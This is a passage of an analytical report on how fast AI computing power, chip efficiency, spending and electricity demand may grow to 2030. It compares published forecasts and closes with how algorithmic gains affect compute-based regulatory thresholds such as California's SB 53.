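The rates and starting points in this projection come from measurements that don't quite match. The 49 percent gain applies to the price of AI chips up to 2025, before memory prices rose sharply, while the $1 trillion also pays for servers, networks and buildings. If buildings make up 35 percent of spending, as at Alphabet, and their cost rises with power, the first column's total for 2030 becomes $8.7 trillion. Counting only AI chips, starting from the $196 billion buyers spent on them in 2025, gives $2.6 trillion for 2030.

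The price trend also adjusts for the number of bits, while Epoch AI states total capacity in H100-equivalents. The 40 percent annual gain in efficiency is uncertain too, because recent gains came almost entirely from smaller number formats. If efficiency improved by 30 percent a year, which is closer to the recent rate for Nvidia's chips, the chips sold in 2030 would need about 270 gigawatts instead of 200.

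Gigawatt figures can refer to the chips alone or to whole data centres. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a total of over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, apparently for the chips alone. Epoch AI's figure of 30 gigawatts for the end of 2025 covers whole data centres.

The first column also assumes that nobody retires a chip before 2030. Replacing old chips would lower the total power but not the spending.

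### Published projections for 2030

Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost and power needs of leading AI supercomputers both doubled every year. Extending their trends, they projected that the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. The largest sites have kept up with this growth so far. Colossus had $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts in March 2025, and yearly doubling from there would give about $22 billion and 950 megawatts in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates the New Carlisle site at about $35 billion and 1.1 gigawatts, though the cost figure may include buildings as well as hardware.

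A single site can stay on such a trend even if the world total slows, because a company can concentrate more of its chips in one place. Projections for the whole industry are much lower than the figures in the table. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency projected that all data centres, including those that don't run AI, would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. The AI chips in the table's first column would use more than twice as much running at half load.

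In the same month, the consulting firm McKinsey projected 156 gigawatts of demand for AI data centres in 2030 and $5.2 trillion of investment by then. Growing from 50 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 156 in 2030 would require yearly additions of power to rise by only 12 percent a year. With efficiency gains of 40 percent a year, the computing power sold would grow 1.6-fold a year. But McKinsey's investment figure already looks low, because spending is near $1 trillion in 2026 and could rise only slightly before 2030 without exceeding the projected total.

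### What happened to an optimistic forecast from 2021

One argument made in 2021 was that AI systems were still far from physical limits on their size. Each layer of a neural network mostly passes data to the next, so a builder could spread the layers over a huge grid of processors in which only neighbours need fast links. With a budget of $10 billion, for example, a fifth of the money would buy 100,000 wafers at $20,000 each, enough for 100,000 wafer-sized processors, and the rest would pay for the other parts.

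Companies have since confirmed that training can be spread over very large systems, and have spent more than $10 billion on a single site. The most powerful site had 80,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Colossus 2 now has more than a million.

The money has bought far less silicon than in the illustration. If a wafer yields 39 good dies, as in Epoch AI's cost model for the B200, the 200,000 GPUs in Colossus came from about 5,100 wafers. At the 2021 ratio, the same $7 billion would have bought 70,000. The gap comes from other costs, not the price of wafers. At the $17,000 per wafer that Epoch AI assumes, wafers account for just over 1 percent of Colossus's hardware cost. The rest went to memory, packaging, servers, networks and suppliers' margins.

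Transistor density is also growing more slowly than forecast. The forecast relied on an industry roadmap and expected about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028. The process Nvidia uses for Rubin fits about 224 million. With the gains TSMC advertises, its A14 process, due in 2028, would fit roughly 340 million.

The forecast was right that AI work could be divided well enough to run on much larger systems, but it greatly overestimated how much silicon a dollar would buy, which matters more for how long the growth can last.

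### Whether GPUs can keep improving

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that run models with low-precision numbers, argued in December 2025 that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he wrote that their performance per dollar had peaked around 2018 and that manufacturers then relied on features they could add only once, such as tensor cores, HBM and smaller number formats. Because those features were nearly exhausted, he expected better racks to help for a while and scaling to continue for perhaps one or two more years.

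Dan Fu, who develops software for GPUs, replied that developers were far from fully using the hardware they already had. Some recent training runs had reached only about 20 percent of their chips' peak arithmetic speed. Fu also pointed out that developers had trained existing models on chips bought a year or more earlier. Newer chips and larger clusters could therefore still produce better models even if GPU design stopped improving.

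Fu's point about utilisation is sound but limited. Raising utilisation from 20 to 50 percent would make the same hardware 2.5 times as productive. That equals one year of growth at the current rate, and it can't be repeated. ByteDance had already reached 55 percent in 2024, so some developers have less to gain.

Rubin is the first real test of Dettmers's claim that meaningful gains have ended. Its dense 4-bit performance is 3.9 times the B200's, without a smaller number format or more compute dies. That is hard to reconcile with his claim, and he was wrong about the next generation's peak speed. But much of the gain came from drawing more power, so he may be right that the easiest gains in efficiency are over.

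Manufacturers can keep improving chips by adding dies to each package long after they have run out of smaller number formats. But adding dies lowers the price of computation much less than smaller formats do, as the B200's production cost showed. Packages with ten compute dies would let companies build faster systems in the same space, but might not make each operation much cheaper. The reported cancellation of the four-die Rubin Ultra also suggests that such packages can arrive late.

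Future gains therefore seem more likely to fall between the projection's first two columns than to match the full recent gains or stop entirely. Nvidia could also raise performance per dollar without any technical progress by cutting its profit margin.

### Whether spending can keep rising

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of AI training compute on the forum LessWrong, expects growth to slow after about 2028. He argues that companies could scale quickly because they started from small budgets, and that they can't keep multiplying budgets that have become enormous unless AI brings in far more revenue. Once spending levels off, computing power can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper.

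At 2.5-fold growth a year, the computing power sold increases tenfold in two and a half years. With flat spending, the same increase takes almost six years if performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, and more than ten years if it improves half as fast.

The accounts of the largest companies support Nesov's concern. Five of them take in cash at a yearly rate of about $720 billion and already spend slightly more than that. If this cash keeps growing by 23 percent a year, it will reach about $1.1 trillion in 2028, but the first column requires $2.8 trillion that year. Even if these companies spent all of their cash on AI, lenders, shareholders and other companies would have to provide the remaining $1.7 trillion.

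AI developers are raising their spending much faster than the industry as a whole. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

A developer can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of its chips. If a company accounts for 10 percent of the world's spending on AI computing and quadruples its spending each year while the total grows 1.7-fold, it would need the entire supply in less than three years. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so the leading developers still have room to grow this way. After that, their scaling could continue only if the whole buildout accelerated, which Epoch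 AI says would take "dramatic economic changes".

Strong demand for tokens is the main reason to think spending could rise for longer than Nesov expects. If customers pay enough for tokens, AI developers can finance more chips from revenue. Fast growth in spending is weaker evidence, because companies sign contracts before they know what customers will pay.

### Whether chips or power run short first

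Chip supply is the tighter limit at present, mostly because of the HBM shortage, which Epoch AI expects to last through 2027.

Nvidia's design choices give mixed evidence about whether chips or electricity are scarcer. The reported increase in Rubin's power rating makes sense if buyers find chips harder to get than electricity. But Rubin's low-power mode suggests that some buyers already have too little power, even if memory is scarcer across the industry.

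Power becomes a much larger problem if chip production catches up, and the problem is also regional because the chips are concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. If that share held and applied to electricity too, the first column would require about 340 gigawatts there by the end of 2030. The whole country now uses around 500 gigawatts on average.

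Memory will therefore probably limit growth through 2027, and power or money will limit it later in the decade. Money may run out before power. In the first column, each gigawatt of new capacity costs about $40 billion in 2030, so a lack of funding would stop many projects before they needed a grid connection.

### Why hardware doesn't settle how capable AI becomes

Forecasts of computing power only partly predict AI's abilities, because developers also learn to get more from each operation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models available, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.

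The limit Kaplan gives, about 10²⁶ operations, is small by current standards. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Kaplan's limit is only 2.6 times as high. At 40 percent utilisation, the 200,000 GPUs that Colossus had in March 2025 could do 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days.

Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, according to Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's example of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. They were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. Reinforcement learning also takes computing power, which a measure of text prediction leaves out.

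*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, hardware growth of 2.5-fold a year has the same effect as 15-fold growth with no algorithmic progress. If hardware growth fell to 1.49-fold a year, the rate with flat spending, and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, combined growth would still be almost ninefold a year. That is a slowdown of only about a fifth on a logarithmic scale.

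Algorithms may not keep improving at the same pace, however, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

**software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45**

If research computing power grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, with the same labour, software progress in this model would be about 20 percent slower after one year and 37 percent slower after two. AI systems that do part of the research would add labour and could offset some of the slowdown.

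Some algorithms also work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might improve efficiency only 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations but fourfold in one of 10²⁵. Some apparent progress in algorithms would then depend on growth in hardware.

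*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much slower growth in computing power could delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a஀software task would take a human if AI agents can complete it at a given success rate. At a 50 percent success rate, the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's forecast based on OpenAI's own projection of its computing power, agents reach 80 percent reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than the past trend suggests. This estimate depends heavily on how closely algorithmic progress follows computing power, and the paper describes its experimental evidence as limited.

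Anthropic's disclosure also showed how little outsiders know about the computing power behind a model. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov cut an earlier estimate of the hardware used for some Claude models from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He also lowered his guess for Anthropic's next very large model from 6 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations to 1.5 × 10²⁷ 16-bit operations.

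These errors matter for regulation as well as for forecasts. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) points out that better algorithms could let powerful models stay below that threshold. backslashN worries that the same trend would undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much computing power dangerous capabilities require. If a model needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods made training three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations.
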